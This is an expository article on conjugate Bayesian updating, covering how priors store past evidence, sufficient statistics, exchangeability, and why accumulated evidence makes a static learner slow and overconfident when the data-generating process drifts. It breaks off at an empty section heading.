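# Conjugate Bayesian updating as a way to retain past evidence, and its weakness when the world changes

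## How a conjugate prior stores past observations

Conjugate Bayesian updating is a method of learning from data that summarizes all past observations in a few numbers. A learner starts with a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, such as the chance that a coin lands heads, and revises it after each observation. If the starting distribution has the right form, each revision only adds to a few stored totals, and the learner can discard the observation. Discarding it loses nothing that matters as long as the process behind the data stays the same. If the process changes, the totals become a problem because they still include observations of the old process.

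### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Call the unknown quantity the parameter and write it θ. For a coin, θ is the probability of heads, or the coin's bias. The prior p(θ) is the learner's distribution over θ before some data x arrive. The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability of those data if θ were the true value. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution after the data:

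p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior's probabilities add up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* describes the prior as expressing degrees of belief before the data and the posterior as expressing them afterwards.

The theorem works equally well on one observation at a time. If the observations are independent once θ is fixed, the likelihood of a whole sequence is a product with one factor per observation, and the learner can multiply the factors in as they come:

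p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(xₙ | θ) × p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to".) The last term is the posterior from the previous step, now used as the prior. The baseline prior is the one the learner held before any data arrived, and every later prior is the posterior from the step before it.

A posterior is a curve over the possible values of θ, and in general the only way to write it down is to list all the factors that went into it, which means keeping the data. The denominator in Bayes' rule is also an integral that may have no exact solution. Fink (1997), in *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors*, calls solving this integral the central practical problem of Bayesian statistics and describes conjugate priors as the answer statisticians worked out before computers were cheap.

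### Conjugacy

A family of priors is conjugate to a likelihood if, whichever member of the family the learner starts from, the posterior is also a member. That is the definition that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give, and the coin is the easiest case to check it on. The Beta distribution with parameters a and b, both positive, has a density proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

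The likelihood of a sequence of tosses is θ^heads × (1 − θ)^tails. Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, and the product is again a Beta density. The whole update is therefore

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + heads, b + tails)

The learner stores two numbers, a and b, and adds one to a after a head or to b after a tail. Its probability for heads on the next toss is a/(a + b), the mean of the Beta distribution with those parameters.

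MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (C)* traces the term "conjugate prior" to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. George Barnard independently developed the same theory and called conjugate families "closed under sampling". In *The Early Statistical Years* (2008), an interview with Raiffa, Fienberg says that special cases date back at least to the nineteenth century, but that he had found no earlier source for the general approach. Raiffa recalled that he and Schlaifer looked for a way to update by algebra because critics thought Bayesian statistics was too hard to carry out.

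Closure under sampling does not by itself single out the priors that people use. Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, pointed out that multiplying every Beta density by the same positive bounded function, of almost any shape, gives another closed family. They proved that, under some regularity conditions, the usual conjugate priors are the ones for which the posterior mean is a linear function of the data. This linearity is why one can read a conjugate prior as a number of past observations.

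### Sufficient statistics

The coin learner can discard its tosses because the likelihood depends on them only through the numbers of heads and tails. Those counts are sufficient statistics, meaning that they hold all the information the data contain about the parameter. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a student who guesses, for each cup of tea, whether the milk or the tea went in first. The number of correct guesses and the total number of guesses are sufficient because, for any given chance of a correct guess, the probability of a particular record depends only on those two numbers.

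Fink explains how to construct a conjugate prior from sufficient statistics. The method splits the likelihood into two factors, one that does not involve the parameter and one in which the data appear only through the sufficient statistics. The family of priors consists of all distributions proportional to the second factor. This family is conjugate whenever a fixed number of statistics can summarise a data set of any size, and the learner then never needs more storage than it had at the start.

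With more than two possible outcomes, the Beta distribution gives way to the Dirichlet, which has one parameter per category. The update adds each category's count to its parameter:

Dirichlet(α₁, …, αₖ) → Dirichlet(α₁ + count₁, …, αₖ + countₖ)

Suppose a learner starts with a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior over the probabilities of sunny, cloudy and rainy days, then records six sunny days, three cloudy days and one rainy day. Its posterior is Dirichlet(7, 4, 2), which gives rain tomorrow a probability of 2/13, or about 15%.

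Measurements on a continuous scale follow the same pattern. Say the learner wants to know a quantity μ and has an instrument whose errors follow a normal distribution with known variance σ². Its prior for μ is normal with mean m and variance v. After n readings with average x̄, Fink's formulas for the new mean and variance are

m′ = (σ²m + vnx̄) / (σ² + vn)  v′ = vσ² / (σ² + vn)

These formulas are easier to read in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. Each reading adds 1/σ² to the precision, and the new mean is the average of the prior mean and the mean of the readings, weighted by their precisions. The formula for v′ depends on the number of readings but not on their values, so the learner's distribution narrows at the same rate whether the readings agree with its prior or contradict it.

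All of these are instances of one rule. An exponential family is a set of distributions that, for a single parameter, one can write in the form

p(x | η) = exp{η T(x) + g(η) + h(x)}

where T(x) is the sufficient statistic and η is the parameter on a convenient scale (for a coin, the logarithm of the odds of heads). The conjugate prior is proportional to exp{η s + ν g(η)}, with two stored numbers s and ν. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives

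(s, ν) → (s + T(x), ν + 1)

so the learner adds the new statistic to the old total and adds one to the count. *Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2016) gives the same update for families with several parameters, where s and T(x) become lists of numbers. In the coin's case T(x) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, s is a, and ν is a + b.

Few distributions outside the exponential families have conjugate priors. *Lightweight Data Fusion with Conjugate Mappings* (2020) slightly overstates this by describing exponential families as the only distributions that have them. Sosa and colleagues give the counterexample of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum, where the learner need only remember how many numbers it has seen and the largest of them. The theorem that Fink cites doesn't cover this case, because its regularity conditions exclude models where the range of possible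 data depends on the parameter. For most models outside the exponential families, no fixed-size summary is sufficient, so a learner that discards its data has to settle for an approximation.

### Evidence weight

Two learners can both give heads a probability of 50% but differ in how much a new toss changes their predictions. One holds Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, which is equivalent to one head and one tail. The other holds Beta(20, 20), equivalent to twenty of each. A single head moves the first learner to 2/3 and the second only to 21/41, or 51%. After ten heads in a row, the first is at 92% and the second at 60%.

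What separates them is evidence weight, the number of observations a belief is worth when set against new ones. (Many authors say pseudo-count.) For a Beta distribution it is a + b. Sosa and colleagues show its role by rewriting the posterior mean after n tosses as a weighted average:

new mean = (a + b)/(a + b + n) × old mean + n/(a + b + n) × observed share of heads

The old belief counts as a + b tosses and the data count as n. Diaconis and Ylvisaker derive the same formula for exponential families and suggest treating the corresponding number as a prior sample size. For the normal distribution this number is σ²/v, so a prior with a quarter of the instrument's variance counts as four readings. The number depends slightly on convention. Someone who uses the peak of a Beta distribution as the estimate, rather than its mean, will count the uniform prior as zero tosses instead of two.

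Evidence weight does not record the source or age of the evidence. Beta(20, 20) could come from a uniform prior updated on 38 real tosses, or from an expert's hunch before any toss. A head from last year adds exactly as much to the parameter a as one from this morning.

### What the learner keeps

A retention rule determines how a learner keeps information from data it no longer stores. In conjugate updating, the rule is to keep the posterior.

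A learner could keep all the raw data. It would then need no retention rule and could reanalyse the data under a different model, but its storage would grow with every observation. At the other extreme, a learner could keep nothing and return to its baseline prior before each new observation. After a hundred tosses, its beliefs would then reflect only that prior and the last toss.

If the model is right, the two numbers stored in the posterior give the same predictions as the full list of tosses would. But suppose one record of 100 tosses has 75 heads followed by 25 tails, and another has the same totals thoroughly mixed. Both lead to the same posterior. Anyone who saw the first list would suspect that something had happened to the coin after toss 75, but a learner that kept only the totals can't check for this because it no longer has the order of the tosses.

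### Exchangeability

So when is it safe to ignore the order? The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti gave the classic answer in 1937. A sequence is exchangeable for someone if its joint probability does not depend on the order of the observations, so that, for example, heads-heads-tails is exactly as probable as tails-heads-heads. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) sets out the theorem that de Finetti drew from this for sequences with two outcomes. If an infinite sequence of tosses is exchangeable, the probability of any particular run of n tosses must have the form

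∫ θ^heads × (1 − θ)^tails dQ(θ)

for some distribution Q. This is just the probability that a Bayesian would compute for a coin with a fixed but unknown bias θ, using Q as the prior. The fixed bias is now a consequence and no longer an assumption. Someone who judges the order irrelevant may, as *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* (2021) puts the point, act as if there were an unknown parameter with a prior over it, whether or not they believe that the coin "has" such a thing.

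Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) notes that under strict independence the past holds no information about the future, so there would be nothing to learn. Exchangeable tosses usually do carry information about one another, because each is evidence about the bias they share.

The theorem also requires that the sequence could go on indefinitely. *Unknown Quantum States* shows why, using the example of two tosses that are certain to differ, with either order equally likely. They pass the symmetry test, but no third toss could differ from both. A learner who sees heads first should expect tails next, so symmetry alone does not guarantee that later tosses will resemble earlier ones.

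For de Finetti, a judgement of exchangeability expresses a person's information about a sequence, not a physical property of the sequence, as *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses. Rationality does not require this judgement. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) adds that for de Finetti it presupposes knowledge of the situation, so ignorance alone does not justify it. Someone who thinks a coin might change should not judge its tosses exchangeable, because for that person the order matters and recent tosses are better evidence about the next one than old tosses are. De Finetti later studied weaker symmetries, which he called partial exchangeability. For instance, tosses of two different coins may be exchangeable within each coin but not between them.

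### When the coin changes

Drift is any change over time in the process that generates the data, and different kinds of drift reduce the value of old evidence in different ways. An example of gradual drift is a coin whose edge wears down, so that its bias changes slowly over thousands of tosses. Old observations become a little less relevant with each toss, so it is natural to discount them. In sudden drift, someone swaps the coin between one toss and the next. Tosses before this change point may be worthless for predicting the new coin, while those after it are as useful as ever. Drift can also be recurring, as when someone switches back and forth between the same two coins, so evidence that misleads after one switch may be accurate again after the next.

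A sudden change is the simplest to follow in numbers. Take a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and a learner with a uniform baseline prior, Beta(1, 1). The learner watches 100 flips, of which 75 are heads and 25 are tails, and discards each one after counting it. Its posterior is

Beta(1 + 75, 1 + 25) = Beta(76, 26)

The evidence weight is 102. The predicted probability of heads is 76/102, or 74.5%, and the distribution's standard deviation is about 4.3 percentage points, so a 25% probability of heads lies more than eleven standard deviations below the mean. The learner has updated correctly so far. After flip 100, someone replaces the coin with one that lands heads 25% of the time. The learner isn't told, and keeps adding one to the first number for each head and one to the second for each tail.

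## The case for keeping all past evidence

Static updating treats the parameter as fixed and gives every past observation equal weight. Its defenders accept that the learner with the swapped coin will predict badly, but they hold that the method makes the best possible use of the data when the model is right. In *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, Zellner (1988) looked for the rule that wastes the least information in turning a prior and a likelihood into a distribution over the parameter. For the measures of information he adopted, that rule is Bayes' theorem, which is "100% efficient" because the output holds exactly as much information as the input. The result takes the prior and likelihood as given, so it offers no protection against a wrong likelihood.

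### What the Beta update guarantees

Go back to the 100 tosses before the swap, with 75 heads and 25 tails. A statistician with the full list updates the uniform prior once and gets Beta(76, 26). Now suppose the learner works in two sittings. The first 40 tosses contain 28 heads, which gives Beta(29, 13). That posterior is the prior for the other 60 tosses, with 47 heads and 13 tails, and the result is

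Beta(29 + 47, 13 + 13) = Beta(76, 26)

Updating on a hundred coin tosses one at a time gives the same posterior as updating on all of them at once. Lê (2025), in *Batch learning equals online learning in Bayesian supervised learning*, describes conjugate updating as the batch computation broken into steps, with no loss of information. Lê also proves a much more general equivalence, which requires the observations to be independent given the parameter but does not require them to follow the same distribution or the prior to be conjugate.

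The order of the tosses affects the intermediate predictions but not the final posterior. Starting from a uniform prior, heads, heads, tails produces Beta(2, 1), Beta(3, 1) and then Beta(3, 2), while tails, heads, heads produces Beta(1, 2), Beta(2, 2) and then the same Beta(3, 2). After two tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 75% in the first sequence and 50% in the second.

Memory stays constant at two numbers, whether there have been a hundred tosses or a million. A linear regression needs more numbers, the running sums of products between its inputs and between inputs and outputs, but their quantity doesn't grow with the data either. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, uses such sums to adapt a layer of a trained neural network in stages. Adding each new batch's sums to the old ones, in any order, gives exactly the ridge regression solution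 (least squares with a penalty on large weights) that joint training on all the batches would have given, without storing the data. Engineers who fit regressions recursively often multiply the old sums at each step by a number called a discount factor. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (2025) points out that a learner meant not to forget might set this factor to one, which is static updating, or even above one, so that old data count for more than new.

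Separate learners can also merge what they know by addition. Say one person watched the first 40 tosses and another the last 60, both starting from the uniform prior. They hold Beta(29, 13) and Beta(48, 14). Adding these gives Beta(77, 27), which is slightly wrong because it includes the uniform prior twice. Subtracting one copy gives Beta(76, 26). Broderick, Boyd and colleagues (2013), in *Streaming Variational Bayes*, give the general rule for any number of learners with a common prior:

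combined totals = prior + sum of (each posterior − prior)

*AFL* (He, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for federated learning, where many clients train a model together without sharing their data. Each client sends a least-squares summary, and the server combines the summaries into exactly the layer that training on the pooled data would produce, however unevenly the data are split among clients. The method trains only one linear layer on top of a frozen network, which *Single-Round Scalable Analytic Federated Learning* (2025) identifies as its main limitation.

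The learner can also undo an update by subtraction. If somebody recorded a tail as a head, the learner can take one off the heads total and add one to the tails total. *Towards Efficient and Exact Forgetting Services in Pre-Trained-Model-based Continual Learning* (2025) applies the idea to classifiers with exact least-squares solutions, which can erase chosen training data completely and keep the rest. So a learner that keeps everything by default can still remove a particular item, as long as someone can identify it.

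### Datapoint retirement

Conjugate totals can store past evidence even for a model that needs raw data for some operations. *Dynamic trees for streaming and massive data contexts* (Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy, 2012) shows this with decision trees that change as data arrive. A tree divides the space of inputs into boxes, called leaves, by rules such as "the first input is at least 3", and fits a simple model inside each leaf. When a new point arrives, the leaf it lands in can stay as it is, merge with its neighbour or split in two. Splitting requires raw data, because the learner has to check which points fall on each side of a possible boundary. The learner therefore has to keep some points for the tree to grow, but its memory would grow without limit if it kept them all.

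Their compromise is to keep a fixed number of points active and retire the rest. Before deleting a point, the learner uses it to update the conjugate prior of the leaf where it lies. In a leaf that predicts categories, this means adding one to a Dirichlet count. The leaf's posterior is then

posterior ∝ likelihood of active points × [likelihood of retired points × baseline prior]

where the bracket is the leaf's current prior. Retiring a point moves its factor from outside the bracket to inside, so the product stays the same, and so do the leaf's predictions. When two leaves merge, the learner adds their retired totals and again gets the posterior that the full data would have given.

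The learner loses information when a leaf splits, because the totals don't record where in the leaf the retired points lay. It can't assign those points to the correct side, so it divides them in proportion to the active points. Suppose a leaf has 60 retired points with an average output of 10, and ten active points, four of them left of the new boundary. The left leaf inherits 24 retired points and the right leaf 36, both with an average of 10, even if 30 of the retired points lay on the left and averaged 5 while the 30 on the right averaged 15. Retired evidence also accumulates while the number of active points stays fixed, so the old totals can eventually prevent new splits altogether.

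It therefore matters which points the learner retires. Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy's selective version retires the active point that least reduces the uncertainty of the predictions around it. The remaining points tend to gather where the output changes fastest, which is where the tree is most likely to need another split.

They tested the method on an artificial function of five inputs, with random noise added and no change over time. Three of the four learners saw 2,000 points. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on separate test data, averaged over 100 repetitions.

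| Learner | Error | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Only 200 points | 1.91 | 1 second |
| 2,000 points, 200 active, random retirement | 1.19 | 33 seconds |
| 2,000 points, 200 active, selective retirement | 0.90 | 45 seconds |
| All 2,000 points kept | 0.84 | 67 seconds |

With a tenth of the raw data in memory, selective retirement achieved about 95% of the improvement that the full data brought over 200 points, compared with about two thirds for random retirement. The ranking was the same for classifying 4,601 emails as spam or not spam.

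This is early work on small data sets, and the comparison doesn't isolate what the priors contributed. The 200-point learner never saw the other 1,800 points, so part of the gain may come from splits that the trees made while those points were still active. A learner that saw all 2,000 points and deleted the old ones without retiring them into the priors would have been a better baseline. The function also never changed, and Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy warn that accumulated priors can do harm when the process behind the data changes.

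### Exact updates do not forget

Machine-learning researchers usually measure forgetting by how much worse a model gets at old tasks after training on new ones. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that this measure doesn't distinguish lost information from justified changes in predictions, and propose a test that needs no old tasks. The learner samples observations from its own predictions, then updates on them as if they were real. Since the observations came from the learner, they contain nothing new. Any one sample may shift its predictions, but the average over all possible samples should match its predictions before the update. If it doesn't, the update has destroyed information. The size of the discrepancy is the learner's "propensity to forget".

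The coin learner passes. At Beta(76, 26) it gives heads a probability of 76/102. It imagines a head with that probability and moves to 77/103, or imagines a tail and moves to 76/103. The average is

(76/102) × (77/103) + (26/102) × (76/103) = 76/102

The full distribution over θ also averages back to Beta(76, 26), so predictions about longer runs of tosses are unchanged on average too. By contrast, a learner that returns to the uniform prior before counting each toss would move from 74.5% to 2/3 after an imagined head and 1/3 after an imagined tail, for an average of about 58%. The average falls because the learner forgets its past evidence.

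Sanati and colleagues prove that every exact Bayesian learner passes, for any number of imagined observations. The proof assumes that the learner follows Bayes' rule exactly, that it predicts by averaging over the parameter, weighted by the posterior, and that its past affects its predictions only through its current state. The remaining assumptions are technical, for example that the likelihoods are finite and that the order of integration can be switched. The proof does not assume that the model is correct.

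That is both the theorem's appeal to a defender of static updating and its limit. A learner that keeps adding the new coin's tosses to Beta(76, 26) does not forget in this sense, however poor its predictions get. Neither does a learner that ignores all data, as Sanati and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately separate forgetting from accuracy because a learner can retain outdated beliefs. The theorem therefore establishes that exact updating preserves what the learner had encoded, whether or not it was worth preserving.

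Approximate updates don't guarantee that the posterior, averaged over the data the model predicts, will equal the prior, as exact updates do. Variational inference, for example, replaces the true posterior with a close match from a simpler family of distributions. The next update starts from that approximation, so whatever it left out is lost. Sanati and colleagues gave the same four observations in different orders to three linear regression learners. The exact learner reached the same posterior each time, but the results of the other two, which used a simplified variational posterior and gradient descent, depended on the order.

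How much approximation matters in practice depends on how the errors build up. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) studies when they stay negligible, so that a chain of approximate updates gives nearly the same result as the full posterior. But in the experiments in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, neural networks trained by gradient descent forgot even when the data distribution was constant, and they learned most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting. This suggests that zero forgetting is not ideal for such networks.

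### Bayesian and ordinary updating compared

*Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features* (Li, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2026) provides a direct comparison. Many systems represent each user or product by a short list of numbers called an embedding. To save memory, they can let different items share entries in one small table, using a hash function to assign entries to each item. But learning about one item then changes the numbers for others that share its entries.

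Li and colleagues give a small example with a table of three entries, all starting at zero. The prediction for item A is the sum of the first and second entries, and the prediction for item B is the sum of the second and third. The correct values are 1 for A and −1 for B. Ordinary online updating, here gradient descent, adjusts the entries after each observation to reduce the latest error. After many observations of A, the entries are ½, ½ and 0. After many subsequent observations of B, they are ½, −¼ and −¾. The prediction for B is now correct, but the prediction for A has fallen from 1 to ¼.

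An exact Bayesian learner avoids this because its posterior records how the entries are related as well as a best guess for each. After A, the posterior puts the sum of the first two entries very close to 1 but leaves their individual values uncertain. When B's data lower the estimate of the second entry, the estimate of the first rises to keep the sum near 1. With standard normal priors and almost no noise, the estimates finish at 1, 0 and −1, and both predictions are right.

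The experiments on real data used variational inference that treated every table entry as independent, so the learner could not store that kind of link between entries, and the guarantee no longer strictly applied. Even so, its accuracy at predicting from census records whether someone earns over $50,000 was 84.1%, against 82.2% for the best of three gradient-descent versions. On a stream of shop sales, its average error was 3.0, against 22.7 for gradient descent, though the gradient-descent result varied enormously between runs. On bank marketing data, the results were practically the same, 89.6% against 89.7%.

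These gains come mostly from protecting shared entries. When Li and colleagues gave every item its own entries, ordinary updating reached 84.2% on the census data and an error of 3.7 on the sales data. Separate entries take far more memory, though, and for the sales data the shared Bayesian table was only 2% of the size of the full one. The result is good evidence for Bayesian updating where memory is tight and items interfere with one another, but weaker evidence that it beats gradient descent in general.

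### The reply to drift

These arguments don't help a learner whose coin has changed. Defenders reply that the updating was correct but the model was wrong. The learner assumed a single θ for every toss, which was false once the coin changed. Under that assumption, the first 100 tosses are evidence about toss 101, so the learner was correct to include them in the update.

The same arithmetic works if the learner knows about the swap and uses one parameter for the first 100 tosses and another for the rest, with independent uniform priors. After the first 100 tosses, it holds Beta(76, 26) for the old coin and Beta(1, 1) for the new one. If the next ten tosses include three heads, its distribution for the new coin is Beta(4, 8), and it gives heads a probability of 33%. It has kept every old toss, but those tosses have no bearing on the new coin. Lê likewise counts the Kalman filter, a method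 from around 1960 for tracking a moving quantity, as a perfect example of online Bayesian learning. Each posterior still supplies the prior for the next step, even though the quantity moves.

The reply is sound within limits, but it requires the learner to know when the swap took place, and to know in time. If the swap in the two-coin model had happened at toss 60 and the learner had found out only at toss 100, its one pair of totals would have covered both coins. It could not have separated the two coins' results without the record of tosses it had already discarded.

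## Why accumulated evidence resists change

A learner that doesn't know about the swap adds the new coin's tosses to the totals from the old one. Suppose it has seen n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and then sees m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Leave out the baseline prior for now, and assume that each coin lands heads exactly as often as expected. The learner's estimate is then

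estimate = (n × p + m × q) / (n + m)

Old and new tosses count in the proportion n to m. The estimate starts at p and ought to be q, so the error that remains after m new tosses is

(p − q) × n / (n + m)

It takes n new tosses to halve this error and 9n to cut it to a tenth. A learner that has seen ten times as many tosses of the old coin therefore needs ten times as many new tosses to reduce the error by the same fraction.

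### The falling learning rate

The learner in the running example holds Beta(76, 26) at the swap. After m new tosses, a quarter of them heads, its estimate of the probability of heads is (76 + m/4)/(102 + m). That falls to 50% after 100 new tosses and to 30% after 908. If the swap had come after 1,000 tosses with the same share of heads, the learner would have held Beta(751, 251) and needed 1,000 new tosses to reach 50% and 9,008 to reach 30%. With real tosses, the results would vary around these figures.

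One can also follow the update toss by toss. Write N for the evidence weight before a toss, and let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then

new estimate = old estimate + (x − old estimate) / (N + 1)

The term in brackets is the latest prediction error. The learning rate, 1/(N + 1), is the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves. The first tail after the swap lowers the estimate from 74.5% to 73.8%. After 1,000 old tosses, the same tail would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) derives the same kind of rule for exponential families with conjugate priors, where the learning rate also decays as the run of data gets longer.

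This decay is desirable for a stable process. George and Powell (2006), in *Adaptive stepsizes for recursive estimation with applications in approximate dynamic programming*, restate the classic result that a learning rate of 1/n, which produces the plain average, gives the best linear unbiased estimate of a fixed mean. They also show that this estimate lags behind when the mean moves, because the rate "drops to zero too quickly".

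The estimate does eventually approach the coin's new bias. The first toss after the change multiplies the expected error by N/(N + 1), the second by (N + 1)/(N + 2), and so on. These factors cancel to leave N/(N + m) after m tosses, which goes to zero, but slowly. With a constant learning rate, the delay would be the same whether the change came after a hundred tosses or a million.

Moens and Zénon (2019), in *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection*, note that animals also tend to become less flexible after long training in a stable environment. They take this as evidence that learning rates adapt to how reliable the animal's model has been. This loss of flexibility fits a falling learning rate, but it doesn't show that animals follow the 1/n rule.

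### Growing confidence in a wrong estimate

When the learner's estimate reaches 50%, its posterior is Beta(101, 101). The standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points, down from 4.3 before the swap, and the true value is now seven standard deviations from the estimate. The table shows both versions of the example, again with expected counts.

| Old tosses | New tosses | Estimate | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Distance to the true 25% (standard deviations) |
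|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 908 | 30% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 75.0% | 1.4 | 36.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 1.1 | 22.4 |
| 1,000 | 9,008 | 30% | 0.5 | 10.9 |

Even in the shorter version, it takes roughly 3,200 new tosses before the truth is within two standard deviations of the estimate.

Why does the learner grow more confident while it is so wrong? Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022), in *BAM*, answer with the law of total variance. For a learner that has data D and is about to see new data D′, the law is

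Var(θ | D) = E[Var(θ | D, D′)] + Var(E[θ | D, D′])

The left side is the learner's current variance. The first term on the right is its variance after the new data, averaged over what those data might be. The second is the variance of its updated estimate across the same possible data. The second term can't be negative, so the average future variance can't exceed the current one.

Nassar and colleagues go too far in concluding that the variance falls on average regardless of the actual distribution of the new data. Both averages use the learner's own predictions, which are wrong after the swap. At Beta(76, 26) the variance is 0.001844. A head would lower it to 0.001815 and a tail would raise it to 0.001860. The learner expects heads 74.5% of the time, which makes the average variance after the next flip 0.001826, a fall. But the new coin lands tails 75% of the time, which makes it 0.001848,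 a slight rise.

A new result can widen a Beta distribution. The blog post *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011) listed the binomial model among those where the variance can only fall, and a reader corrected it with an example. Starting from a uniform prior, the variance is 2/75 after three successes and rises to 2/72 after three further failures. Cook (2026) proves in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* that a result always reduces the variance if the learner's odds against it were no more than 2 to 1. After the first 100 tosses, the coin learner's odds against a tail are 76 to 26, or nearly 3 to 1, so this guarantee does not cover a tail.

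The widening doesn't last, though. With expected counts, the standard deviation rises from 4.29 percentage points to 4.31 after six new tosses, and by the fourteenth it is below where it started. The formula for the variance explains why:

variance = estimate × (1 − estimate) × 1/(N + 1)

The product of the first two factors grows as the estimate approaches 50%. The last factor, the learning rate, falls with every toss, whether or not the result is surprising. So the tails that briefly make the learner less certain still make it slower to learn. Cook (2026) similarly notes in *Posterior variance* that unexpected data can raise the variance of a Beta distribution, but its precision, here the evidence weight, always increases.

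In the normal model with known noise, the posterior variance falls with every reading, even a surprising one. Nassar and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where the variance depends on the inputs but not on the outputs. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, a fictional stock's daily price varies around $10, with a standard deviation of $1, until day 20, and around $20 after that. By day 40, a trader who started with a flat prior and averaged every price would estimate the mean at about $15, with a standard deviation of 16 cents. Prices near $15 would have been very rare both before and after the change.

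A person watching the coin would probably notice the swap much sooner. Suppose three of the first ten new tosses are heads. A coin with a 75% bias would give three heads or fewer in ten tosses only about 0.35% of the time. Yet the static learner's estimate only falls from 74.5% to 70.5%. All its hypotheses are fixed biases, so it can't treat a run of tails as a sign that someone changed the coin. Nassar and colleagues call standard Bayesian inference an "open-loop procedure" because it produces a posterior however badly the model fits.

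Other models allow a second explanation for an extreme reading. *Adding more information can make the variance go up* gives the example of measurements whose errors follow a t distribution with few degrees of freedom, which allows occasional extreme values. An extreme reading is then evidence that the noise is larger than the learner thought, so the learner's uncertainty can rise.

### Where the posterior ends up

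After a single permanent swap, the new tosses eventually outnumber the old and the estimate approaches 25%. If the coin keeps changing, there may be no true value for the estimate to approach.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where a posterior goes when the model is wrong. Under certain conditions, its probability ends up on a set of parameter values that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. If the model is right, this set contains only the true value. If not, the set contains the best available approximations to the truth, as Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, explains. "Best" here means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution P:

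D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

This is how much lower the data's log probability is under Q than under P, on average per observation.

Half of the first 200 tosses come from each coin. A fixed bias of 50% has a divergence of 0.131 from either coin. A fixed bias of 75% matches the first coin exactly but has a divergence of 0.549 from the second, so its average is 0.275. A bias of 25% has the same average, so 50% is closest to the history as a whole. If the tosses include exactly 100 heads and 100 tails, the record is about three trillion times as probable under a bias of 50% as under either of the true biases. The learner therefore has good evidence for 50% over the other fixed values, even though neither coin had that bias. In general, the closest fixed bias is the average of the biases over all the tosses.

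Berk's theorem assumes that all observations come independently from one distribution, so it doesn't strictly cover this case. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect what they observe. For example, a gambler might choose one of our two coins before each toss, wrongly believing that they have the same bias. If the gambler has picked the 75% coin for 80% of a long series of tosses, the posterior will be concentrated near 65%. If the gambler's habits change, the posterior will follow each coin's share of all tosses so far, even if that share never settles. The paper proves this for every prior that gives some probability to every region of parameter values.

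A learner with a wrong model may never settle on a stable answer. Berk's paper includes an example in which the posterior never converges to any distribution over the asymptotic carrier. The same thing happens when a learner tosses a fair coin but considers only two biases, 75% and 25%, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds wander and the learner is at times almost certain of each wrong value. The Beta learner doesn't have this problem, since only one fixed bias is closest to the truth. Berk (1970) showed in *Consistency a Posteriori* that exponential-family models generally avoid it too.

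Letting a model fit more shapes of distribution does not let it account for change over time. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a result like Berk's for models with infinitely many parameters, but again for data from one distribution. If the stock trader's model could fit any fixed shape, it would fit two humps, one around $10 and one around $20. On day 40 it would still give about half its probability to prices around $10, even though the stock left that range 20 days earlier.

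### A success rate that rises and falls

Nassar and colleagues tested static updating on a success rate that never stops moving. At each step t the learner saw the results of 15 trials, each with success probability

θ = 0.5 + 0.3 × sin(2πt/100)

so the rate swung between 20% and 80% and back every 100 steps. Over 20 runs, the static learner's estimate typically settled near the average of 50%, with an extremely small variance. The formulas above suggest how far off it would be along the way. At step 75 the true rate is at its lowest, 20%. The static estimate would be about 56%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

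The experiment confirms the arithmetic prediction in a setting where the model's only error is treating the rate as fixed. 50% is the correct long-run average, but the learner mistakenly uses it, with great confidence, as the rate for the next trial.

False confidence can do more damage when the learner also chooses what to observe. Nassar and colleagues tested Thompson sampling, which chooses among options with unknown payoffs by drawing a random value from each option's posterior and picking the option with the highest draw. As the posteriors narrow, the draws vary less, so the learner rarely returns to an option that once looked poor. In this test, the payoffs switched back and forth between two values, and Thompson sampling with static updating failed to track them and lost heavily.

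### Trees that stayed deep

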